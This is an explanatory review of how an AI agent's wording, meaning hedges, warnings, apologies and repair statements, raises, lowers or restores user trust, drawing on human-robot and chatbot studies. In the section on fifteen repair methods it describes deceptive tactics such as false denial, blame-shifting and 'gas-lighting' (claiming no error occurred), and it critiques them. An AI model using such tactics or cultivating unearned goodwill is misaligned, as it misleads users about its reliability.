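# How the wording of conversational agents raises, lowers and restores user trust

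## What it means for trust to match reliability

A conversational agent is a program that people use by writing or talking to it, such as a chatbot like ChatGPT, a voice assistant, or a robot that answers questions. These agents are often right and sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones, so users have to decide which to act on. Designers try to help by having the agent open a shaky answer with "I'm not sure, but", warn about a kind of task it does badly, or apologise after an error. Such phrases can change how much people trust an agent without necessarily helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

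### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines borrowed heavily from research on trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. This definition separates trust from predictability and cooperation, which can look like it. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a manager would punish any betrayal.

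Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability (skill in a specific domain), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable). Because ability is specific to a domain, trust should be too. A user might sensibly trust a chatbot to correct grammar but not to find legal precedents.

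In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied these ideas to autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They defined reliance as behaviour, which with a conversational agent means accepting, checking or rejecting what it tells you. They also recast the grounds of trust as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), because automation has no intentions of its own and any benevolence has to be the designers'. But they expected people to read motives into machines, especially machines that speak.

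Reliability is the share of an agent's statements that are correct in a given kind of task. It is the easiest part of trustworthiness to measure.

### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite pilots who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) give a chatbot example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up.

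Undertrust leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. This harm attracts less notice because nobody investigates when a user rejects a correct answer.

Trust calibration means matching trust to the agent's actual capability. Lee and See added two refinements that are important for wording. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system over the long run. Specificity at the level of a single answer is what this literature calls discrimination, the user's ability to tell the agent's correct statements from its wrong ones. A user can have the right amount of trust on average and still lack this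 ability.

### What counts as a verbal cue

A verbal cue is wording, written or spoken, that an agent uses to signal how far people should rely on it. Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", weaken a particular claim. Disclaimers state the agent's general limits. Warnings, apologies and expressions of confidence also count, whether the designer wants to reduce excessive trust or repair lost trust.

Wording can affect people for reasons unrelated to reliability. Lee and See report research in which computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while those that used "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive users. A "perhaps" meant to signal doubt may simply suit some users' temperament.

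A spoken agent's tone, rhythm and hesitation are cues separate from its wording. If an experiment changes the script and the voice together, researchers cannot tell which one affected trust. On-screen indicators, such as a confidence percentage, a warning icon or a link to a source, are also separate from wording. Biswas and Lin made this distinction in a study of logged chatbot conversations. A phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice" suggests evidence, while a link lets the user inspect it. Among 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 percent of the agents' answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address that the user could follow.

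### A hundred questions

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Ann accepts 80 percent of its answers, regardless of whether they are correct. Ben accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose a general warning, "This assistant can make mistakes", then makes Ann more cautious, so that she accepts 60 percent of its answers, right and wrong alike.

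How many errors each of them ends up with depends on what happens after a rejection, so the table gives three possibilities.

| | Ann | Ben | Ann after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 63 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 9 | 18 |
| **Total accepted** | **80** | **72** | **60** |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 7 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 21 | 12 |
| Final errors if the user looks up every rejected answer and finds the truth | 24 | 9 | 18 |
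| Final errors if the user's own answer is right half the time | 34 | 23 | 38 |
| Final errors if there are two options and rejecting one means choosing the other | 38 | 16 | 46 |

Ann agrees with the agent 80 times and Ben 72, so a researcher who recorded only how often they agreed would see little difference between them. But Ben makes far fewer errors in every row.

The row where users fall back on their own knowledge follows from a simple rule:

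final errors = wrong answers accepted + (answers rejected × chance that the user's own answer is wrong)

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same totals by adding up the three ways a user can finish with a correct answer. The user and the agent may both be right, the user may be right and reject wrong advice, or the user may be wrong and take right advice. If the user is right half the time, independently of the agent, Ann finishes with 35 + 3 + 28 = 66 correct answers and Ben with 35 + 10.5 + 31.5 = 77.

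The warning did lower Ann's trust, and it cut the number of wrong answers she accepts from 24 to 18. An evaluation that counted only those would call it a success. But she now rejects 28 right answers where she used to reject 14, and exactly 70 percent of what she accepts is correct, the same as before. She has become more sceptical without becoming any better at spotting errors. By the rule above, her extra caution reduces her final errors only if her own answers are right more than 70 percent of the time, which is to say only if she is better than the agent. (In that case she should ask why she is using it.)

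Aiming for an exact match does not help either. If the warning brought Ann's acceptance to 70 percent, equal to the agent's reliability, she would accept 21 wrong answers and reject 21 right ones. On two-option questions, that makes 42 errors, compared with 30 if she accepted every answer.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, gives each of these things a number. Sensitivity measures discrimination, and the criterion measures the general lean towards accepting or rejecting:

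d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. Ann's d′ stays at zero after the warning, and only her criterion changes, from −0.84 to −0.25, where a negative value means a lean towards accepting. Ben's d′ is about 1.8, but general caution would lead even a user this discerning to reject more good advice. If the same warning moved him to a neutral criterion and left his d′ unchanged, he would accept five or six wrong answers instead of nine, and reject about 13 right ones instead of seven.

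A blanket warning may do good even if it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, for instance when accepting one wrong drug dose does far more harm than double-checking ten right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides a user's losses into those caused by following the agent too often or too seldom and those caused by failing to tell one case from another. A general disclaimer can reduce only the first kind. Reducing the second takes a cue that varies with the answer, or some other way for the user to check.

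### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. The most common one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automation in general, has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and many studies average all twelve into one score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that a single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A warning might therefore make people warier without making them less trusting, and an averaged score would not distinguish the two effects.

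Even a good trust questionnaire may not predict what people do. Lee and See argue that intentions and circumstances also affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, find it more trouble than it is worth, or feel more confident working by hand. They cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more. Conversely, the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI bad at mathematics but used it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," so lowering that student's trust further would probably not change their behaviour.

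People's ratings of an adviser and their reliance on it can diverge within one experiment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) paired people with AI advisers of different quality. When participants never learned the correct answers, they relied on good and bad advisers about equally. They still noticed some of the difference, since their ratings of how persuasive and how deceptive the adviser was varied with its quality.

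Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a user who agrees with the agent may have followed its advice or may have already thought the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which addressed this problem by having people answer before and after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people dropped a wrong answer for correct advice, or kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. The review also concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

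Logs of real conversations are harder to interpret. Biswas and Lin found that 28.7 percent of users' replies to checkable claims asked for support or disputed the answer. In the remaining cases the users carried on, but some may have checked the claim elsewhere, which a transcript does not record. The best evidence of whether a verbal cue works is how often people accept the agent's answers when it is right compared with when it is wrong.

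### What the model's confidence can tell a user

"Calibration" also has a technical sense that does not involve users. A model is calibrated when the confidence it computes or states matches how often it is right. For example, 60 percent of the answers it gives with 60 percent confidence should be correct. This too can hold without any discrimination between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to doubt. A model that hedged every answer equally would leave its users in Ann's position.

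Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as is typical. To bring its errors down to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. If it used the same scores to hedge answers instead of withholding them, it would hedge those same correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead people to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

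User calibration is a further step, because users see only the model's text, not its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old models now, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

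Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and analysed only the trials where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. On those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the standard explanations had. This is evidence that ordinary words can convey some of a model's confidence to a user, though the researchers selected the matching trials afterwards and did not test a system that chose its wording live.

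Participants had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

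## A catalogue of utterances that lower or restore trust

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 ways for a machine to restore trust, called trust repair, and six ways to lower it, called trust dampening. The pairing came from John Gottman's research on couples, which identified things partners do to rebuild trust when it is too low and to reduce it when it is too high.

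Although the paper refers to robots, it includes any software agent as a possible teammate, so the list also covers chatbots. The paper is theoretical. It offers ten propositions for other researchers to test, reports no experiment, and deliberately leaves open how to measure trust. The methods on the list are therefore only candidates, and some are bad.

In this theory, a trust stance is a person's attitude to relying on a particular teammate for a particular task. A trust violation is a mismatch between that stance and how trustworthy the teammate turns out to be. Even a pleasant surprise counts as a violation, because an agent that does far better than usual by luck gives its user a false picture of how reliable it is.

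People correct how much they trust an agent by watching what it does, which de Visser and colleagues call passive calibration. In active calibration, the agent estimates what the user believes about its abilities, compares that with its own estimate, and says so if the two differ.

### Four situations

An agent has to predict its own failures to warn users in time. De Visser and colleagues sort cases by whether the agent predicted a failure and whether it failed, and they name the four results using terms from signal detection theory. Here the theory describes how an agent distinguishes its coming failures from its successes, rather than how a user distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The sample sentences below are written for an imagined assistant that reads scanned rental contracts.

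| | A violation occurs | No violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent expected one** | *Hit.* Lower expectations beforehand, then refer back to the warning. "This page is handwritten, so I may misread the figures." Later: "As I feared, I misread the rent." | *False alarm.* The agent gives the same warning, then reads the page correctly. |
| **The agent did not expect one** | *Miss.* Repair trust afterwards. "I'm sorry, I misread the rent. It is £950." | *Correct rejection.* Nothing special to say. General openness about how the agent works still helps. "The rent is £950, from clause 4." |

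De Visser and colleagues suspect that misses are the most common of the four in practice. They are ambivalent about false alarms. A needless warning may prompt the user to guide the agent more closely, but an agent that repeatedly criticizes itself may lose trust it deserves.

Warnings are more useful the better the agent predicts its own errors. Suppose the agent that gets 70 of 100 questions right warns before 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 14 of its 70 right ones. Of the 34 answers with a warning, 59 percent are wrong, compared with 15 percent of the other 66, so a user who double-checks only the answers with warnings is checking those most likely to be wrong. If the same 34 warnings fell at random, about 30 percent of the answers would be wrong in both groups, and the warnings would not help the user decide which answers to check. Current models are closer to the useful case than to the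 random one, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that designers who wanted to catch most errors would have to accept many false alarms.

The paper defines a violation as a mismatch between the trustworthiness a user observes and the user's stance, which creates two problems for the scheme. If a warning works, the user expects the error that follows, so no violation occurs and the warning counts as a false alarm instead of a hit. An error that nobody notices isn't a violation either, yet unnoticed errors are the ones a chatbot's users most need help with. Designers would do better to read the table as being about errors, whether or not they disappoint anyone.

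### Six ways to lower trust

Three of the six dampening methods concern the task at hand. The agent can lower expectations by warning that it may do badly under current conditions, express less confidence in what it is about to do, or warn a teammate in time for them to take over part of the work. Saying "This page is handwritten, so I may misread the figures" does a little of each.

Another two utterances concern the agent in general. It can warn that it can't do certain tasks, or describe the tasks it can do, in which domain and under what circumstances. For example, it could say, "I can read printed contracts in English, but not handwriting."

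The last method is to ask for assistance: "I can't make out the figure in clause 4. Can you read it to me?"

A cue must vary from answer to answer to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and warnings about the current task can do this. A general statement of the agent's limits helps in the same way only if users can recognise the cases it covers, as anyone can with handwriting. Asking for help is the most useful, because the agent identifies exactly where it is weak and gives no wrong answer for the user to accept.

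Accurate information about one component's faults can also lower trust in components that work well. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones and could inspect each image before judging whether the software had identified it correctly. In one condition, one drone was faulty and the other three made no errors. People who received no information about performance checked all four about equally. Those who received it checked the faulty drone most and made more accurate judgements. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than people in a group where all four were perfect. The information came from the experimenters' system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a statement from a drone would have the same effect.

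The paper is inconsistent about when an agent should use dampening. De Visser and colleagues call it a "reactive approach", for use after a lucky guess or an unnoticed mistake. But for a hit, they advise lowering expectations before the attempt, and in one of their propositions dampening adjusts expectations "in the face of anticipated errors". They also recommend it when a person starts using a new machine, because expectations tend to be too high then, although there is nothing yet to react to.

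None of the six methods quite fits the two occasions in the definition, though suitable wording would be easy to write. After a lucky guess, the assistant might say, "I guessed that figure and it happened to be right." After an unnoticed mistake, it might say, "The rent I gave you ten minutes ago was wrong, so check anything you worked out from it." The second sentence helps the user more than most of the six methods because it identifies a specific error that the user has already accepted.

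Repair doesn't have a single timing either. The paper calls it reactive as well, but its list includes an apology that the agent delays until it next faces a similar task. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot explains itself during the violation. It is therefore simplest to use "dampening" and "repair" for the direction in which a designer wants trust to move, and to decide separately when the agent should speak. Experiments can then test whether speaking before an error works better than speaking after it.

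### Fifteen ways to restore it

The repair methods fall into five groups. Suppose the assistant has told a tenant that the rent is £450 when the contract says £950.

| Group | Methods on the list | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies | A plain apology; one with a promise to improve; one that faults another party; one that faults a process; one saved until the next similar task | "I'm sorry, I misread the rent. From now on I'll check handwritten figures twice." |
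| Accounts of the cause | Recognition; explanation | "The first digit was smudged, and I took a 9 for a 4." |
| Reassurance | A claim to have the situation under control; a claim of expertise | "I know what happened, and I'm very good at reading contracts." |
| Denial and blame | A plain denial of fault; one that faults another party; one that faults a process; blaming someone without denying or apologising | "The figure is wrong, but that isn't my fault. Your scan was blurred." |
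| Playing down the error | Downgrading, which admits the error but makes light of it; "gas-lighting", which states that no error occurred | "It's only one figure." Or: "There was no mistake." |

Some of these are hard to tell apart. The paper describes both recognition and explanation as dealing with an error's cause without acknowledging fault. It also defines an apology as an admission of fault, but lists apologies that blame someone else.

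The list leaves out compensation, which Nagy, Khavas and colleagues found to be the most effective repair in their experiment. It also leaves out correcting the mistake, which a tenant who was told the wrong rent would presumably want more than an apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing.

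A fair way to judge each repair is by what the user learns from it about the agent's next answer. The explanation about the smudged digit does well because the tenant now knows to recheck anything smudged. The promise to check twice is informative if the assistant will do so and risky if it won't. *Oops, I Did It Again* also cites a finding that a promise followed by another failure lowers trust more than saying nothing does. A plain apology may comfort the tenant, but it gives no information about which other figures to doubt. A claim of expertise is also uninformative unless the tenant has some reason to believe it.

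Gas-lighting fails this test. The agent uses it after making an error, so what it says is false by definition, and a user who believes it keeps both the wrong answer and the misplaced trust. Denial, however, can be true. If the tenant's scan really was blurred, saying so protects trust that the assistant deserves and lets the tenant know that a better scan is needed.

Denial has mixed effects on trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a study of delivery robots, denial kept high trust high by shifting the blame, but the researchers advised against it when the robot was at fault. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair at all. By the standard of calibration, a false denial is a bad repair whether or not it preserves trust, and it is worst when it does, because users then trust the agent more than they should.

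De Visser and colleagues attach no such warning to their list. They do say that their model assumes sincere, benevolent teammates, and an agent that denies a plain error hardly fits that assumption. But their definition of repair is a larger problem than a few dishonest entries. They define it as behaviour that aims to open up another party's trust stance, whether or not that stance was too closed to begin with. In their 2023 paper, they draw repair as an arrow that raises undertrust to the right level, as if trust were always too low after an error.

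Restoring trust is often not an improvement. Imagine a user who thinks an agent is right 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 70 percent. After an error, the user's estimate falls to 75 percent, which is still too high but much closer. A sincere and well-worded apology then raises it to 85 percent. The apology would count as a successful repair on a questionnaire, even though it left the user worse off by making their estimate less accurate.

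### Low trust where nothing has gone wrong

Trust can also be too low before an agent has made any error. Huang and Li (2023), in *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration*, think "repair" is the wrong word for raising trust in such cases, because no trust has been lost. They propose "trust promoting", which covers raising trust that is too low at the first meeting or after a violation. De Visser and colleagues had briefly mentioned an "initial distrust bias" that repair might address, but nearly all their repair methods are meant for use after a mistake.

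Huang and Li trace low initial trust to alarming media stories, bad experiences with other devices, and a general dislike of algorithms. In one experiment they cite, people rated paintings lower when they thought an AI had made them. An apology would make no sense to a user who distrusts an agent for these reasons. A truthful record might help, such as "On 200 contracts like this one, I read the rent correctly 196 times." Something similar worked for music recommendations, which people tend to regard as a matter of taste and so not suited to a machine. People were more willing to trust an algorithm's choice after being told that personality traits, which are measurable, can determine what music suits a person.

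The wider term also covers methods that have little to do with evidence. Huang and Li list human-like features among the ways to promote trust, and report that people trusted a robot more after helping it by pressing a button. They acknowledge that a human-like manner can also produce overtrust, and suggest making the robot less human-like for people who already trust it too much. People don't learn how often a robot is right by pressing a button. If their trust was too low, pressing it may still improve their calibration, but only by luck, and a user whose trust was already at the right level would end up trusting the robot too much.

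### A running balance of good and bad exchanges

De Visser and colleagues' main addition to earlier theories is relationship equity, the goodwill that two parties gain or lose over their whole history rather than in a single exchange. They compare it to a bank account. Good exchanges raise the balance, bad ones lower it, and the balance affects how each party sees the next event. A user with a large positive balance may overlook an error that would end the relationship if the balance were already negative.

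The idea again comes from Gottman, who plotted the running total of positive minus negative expressions in couples' conversations. Couples who kept a surplus tended to do better, and later studies found that the ratio of positive to negative behaviour also predicted performance in human teams. De Visser and colleagues apply this to machines and propose that a robot should track the running total and act on it.

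They describe equity as a running total, but say that in practice the best measure is the area under the graph of that total. The two can differ a great deal. If a good exchange counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, then:

balance after exchange *t*: B(t) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ

area after *n* exchanges: E = B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)

Two agents might each have eight exchanges with a user, six good and two bad. If one makes both its errors at the start, its balance runs −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. If the other makes them at the end, its balance runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4. Both finish on 4, but the area is 6 for the agent that erred early and 30 for the agent that erred late.

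Measured by area, the user has five times as much goodwill towards the agent that has just started to fail. People may well feel this way. Huang and Li cite a study in which users with high expectations of an automated system adjusted well when it improved and poorly when it declined. But using area to decide which agent to rely on would favour the wrong one, because an agent's latest errors are often the best clue to how it will do next.

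De Visser and colleagues count jokes, small talk and admissions of vulnerability, as well as good answers, as sources of goodwill. A pleasant assistant could therefore build up enough goodwill to lose less trust when it makes errors, even if its answers are no more accurate.

The balance is supposed to affect how closely the two parties check each other. De Visser and colleagues predict that when equity is low, teammates will rely on formal work agreements, which state who owes what to whom and under what condition. For example, the assistant might owe the tenant the clause number whenever it quotes a sum of money. When equity is high, teammates will drop such rules and work informally, in what the researchers call a less controlling atmosphere. This saves effort between well-matched colleagues, but it can also lead a user to stop checking. The clause number lets the tenant catch a wrong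 figure however friendly the assistant has been, so there is a case for keeping that rule even when the relationship is going well.

In an experiment that the University of Michigan reported, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This result fits the idea of an emotional account that can be emptied, but three mistakes are also good evidence that a robot is unreliable, so sensible users would have trusted it less without keeping any such account. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare agents with identical records of right and wrong answers but different amounts of friendly talk.

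### A robot that turned on its partner

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, tested several of these ideas in the laboratory. Each participant played a version of the party game Activity with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall. The robot mimed or described a word, and the participant guessed it. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a technique known as the Wizard-of-Oz method. Participants knew that wrong guesses could lose them the prize, a chocolate, so they had at least a little at stake.

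The game had five parts, always in the same order. The robot began by showing that it knew the rules and could handle the task. It then tried to build a shared setting by referring to objects in the room. In the third part it described its weaknesses and how it took in information, to prepare its partner for possible errors. In the fourth it became mean, or suddenly played against its own teammate. In the fifth it admitted its faults, showed remorse and behaved well from then on. Jelínek and Fischer included the good behaviour so that the apology would be more than empty words.

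After each part, participants filled in a questionnaire that measures trust in a robot's performance separately from trust in its moral character. Twenty-four people took part, but technical problems with the robot spoiled ten sessions, leaving 14 for analysis. Trust differed across the five parts (p < 0.001). It was lower after the robot's bad behaviour than at the start (p = 0.005), and it rose again after the apology and good conduct (p = 0.01). The fall was mainly in moral trust, which dropped clearly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

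The split makes sense, since the robot had been unkind rather than incompetent. For the same reason, the result has limited relevance to chatbots, whose usual fault is an unintended wrong answer.

The experiment shows that ratings of one robot can fall and rise again within a single session, but not why they rose. Participants heard an apology and then saw good conduct before rating the robot again, and no group received only one of the two. Perhaps the good conduct alone restored trust. Because the order was fixed, trust might also have recovered without either once the robot stopped being nasty, since almost any behaviour would seem good by contrast. Comparing four groups would settle most of this: one with both the apology and good conduct, one with only the apology, one with only good conduct, and one in which the robot simply returned to neutral play.

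The statistics are also fragile with only 14 people. Five parts make ten pairs to compare, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The rise after the apology would not be significant at that level.

The third part of the game, the attempt to dampen trust, bears most directly on warnings. Jelínek and Fischer had hypothesised that a robot could dampen trust as well as build, violate and repair it. But they report no comparison showing that trust fell when the robot described its limits, and they name transparency as a subject for further work. They also did not measure whether participants became better at spotting the robot's misleading clues.

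Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of an apology. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed at a task and then apologised with a sad face, and participants rated their trust before it did anything else. On a task that involved delivering materials, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 percent of the loss. On a second task, it recovered 38 percent. Participants regained this trust without seeing the robot perform any better, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the words from that of the sad face.

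## A one-sentence warning in a drone inspection task

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested words separately from facial expressions in an experiment with a simulated drone. One group of participants received a written warning, while other groups received a cartoon face, a warning sign or a sound. The cue appeared only when a participant seemed to be trusting the drone too much. Okamura and Yamada call this adaptive trust calibration, as opposed to displaying reliability information continuously. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), a paper on human-robot teams, treats such cues as a way to both dampen and repair trust.

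### Detecting overtrust from a choice

The method is for tasks that either the user or the agent can do. It involves four probabilities:

- A, the chance that the agent succeeds (its reliability)
- T, the user's estimate of A (their trust)
- M, the chance that the user succeeds by hand
- S, the user's estimate of M (their self-confidence)

By the usual definition, a user overtrusts the agent when T is greater than A. But a program can't observe T, and asking people to rate their trust would keep interrupting their work. Okamura and Yamada therefore infer it from what the user does. Somebody who hands a task to the agent presumably expects it to do better than they would themselves. This gives two tests:

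overtrust: T > S and M > A

undertrust: T < S and M < A

Identifying overtrust or undertrust requires knowing whether the user chose to rely on the agent and estimating how often each of them would succeed. If the user would get 80 percent of cases right, handing the task to an agent that gets 50 percent right is overtrust, and refusing help from one that gets 90 percent right is undertrust.

These tests detect only mistakes that lead to a worse choice. A user who thinks the agent is right 95 percent of the time, when it is really right 85 percent of the time, trusts it too much by the usual definition. But if she would be right 80 percent of the time on her own, she should still rely on it, so the test detects no mistake. The test can also count a mistake about something else as overtrust. Suppose she knows that the agent is right 70 percent of the time, but thinks she would be right 60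 percent of the time on her own when she would really be right 80 percent. If she relies on the agent because she underestimates herself, the test classifies this as overtrust even though her trust in the agent is accurate.

At each checkpoint on the drone's route, the program marks the participant's choice as doubtful if they picked the drone while M was greater than A. It gives a warning when the current choice and at least one of the previous two are marked. For example, if M stays greater than A, a participant who picks the drone, inspects by hand, then picks the drone again gets a warning on the third choice, but one could rely on the drone at every third checkpoint without ever getting a warning.

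### Potholes in a thunderstorm

Participants inspected roads for potholes in a browser-based simulator. At each checkpoint they pressed "Auto" to have the drone do the inspection, or "Manual" to look at the image and decide for themselves. Okamura and Yamada told them that people inspecting manually were right about 75 percent of the time, and that the drone was very reliable but could vary with the weather. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants never learned whether a report was correct.

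For the first six checkpoints the weather was good and the drone was right 90 percent of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen, and the drone's reliability fell to 50 percent. People who inspected by hand in the storm got 86 percent right, so choosing "Auto" was now the less accurate option.

Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time, which left 116 for analysis. One group got no cue. The others got a red warning triangle, a tone that fell in pitch, a drone with cartoon eyes, or a balloon with the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the participant pressed "Auto". The table compares the groups over the last six of the 15 checkpoints analysed. All six were in the storm. The final column is calculated from the published figures and assumes that people were right 86 percent of the time when working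 by hand and the drone was right 50 percent of the time.

| Cue | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm | Accuracy expected from the share inspected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% | 58% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% | 63% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% | 65% |
| Cartoon | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% | 63% |
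| Sentence | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% | 73% |

The four groups given a cue all inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than in good weather, while the group without a cue did not. When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups, they found clear differences only for the warning sentence. The group shown this sentence inspected by hand more often than the groups given no cue (p < 0.01) or the cartoon (p = 0.04).

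Sensitivity, d′, was also higher with the warning than with no cue (p = 0.04). Here d′ measures how well the participant and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without, not how well participants distinguished the drone's right reports from its wrong ones. In the storm the drone was close to guessing, so there was little to separate its right reports from its wrong ones. The sensible response was to stop using it, and the warning got more people to do so.

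Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.18), but the final column of the table suggests that the one-sentence warning did help and the experiment was too small to show it. In every group, accuracy was within two percentage points of what the share of roads inspected by hand predicts. The sentence group's 12-point lead over the group with no cue is therefore about what its extra manual inspections should produce, which also suggests that the warning didn't make anybody better at spotting potholes.

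In the example of a hundred questions, Ann's extra caution would have helped only if she was better than the agent. Under Okamura and Yamada's test, the warning appears only in that situation. The warning is therefore more useful than a permanent disclaimer, though less precise than a well-placed hedge on a single answer.

The results call for caution because 40 percent of participants dropped out, leaving groups of 18 to 29 people. The paper does not report how many people started in each group, so readers cannot tell whether drop-out differed between them.

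### Why the sentence worked better than the sign

Okamura and Yamada guess that the word "choice" explains the difference. The triangle, the tone and the cartoon signalled only that something was wrong, while the sentence referred to the decision the participant had just made. They tentatively advise designers to use noticeable cues that point towards the user's next action.

The experiment can't confirm this, because the cues differed in much more than that one word. Participants, for instance, had to hear the tone over thunder and the noise of the drone. A better test would compare several sentences, such as "The drone is unreliable in this weather" and "This choice might not be a good idea", in the same balloon.

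It is also unclear whether the sentence changed people's trust or just their behaviour. There were only two buttons, so a warning against one was in effect advice to press the other. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, says the wording of a later warning was kept indirect so that people would reconsider their choice rather than blindly obey. Participants did not rate their trust after the warnings, but some evidence suggests they were doing more than obeying each one. By the last checkpoint analysed, most of the sentence group had stopped pressing "Auto" without needing a fresh reminder, and only 7 percent still triggered a warning, compared with 50 to 63 percent in the other groups that received cues.

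### Why the gauge had so little effect

The participants with no cue could see the storm, hear it, and watch the gauge drop. They still left 78 percent of inspections to the drone. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that continuously displaying an automated system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that people noticed the gauge but did not work out what it meant for their next decision. The cue came immediately after a bad choice, so the connection was easier to see. They also describe a trap in which people need new evidence to correct their trust but may not get any until they change what they are doing. A participant who always pressed "Auto" never found out how easy the potholes were to spot by hand.

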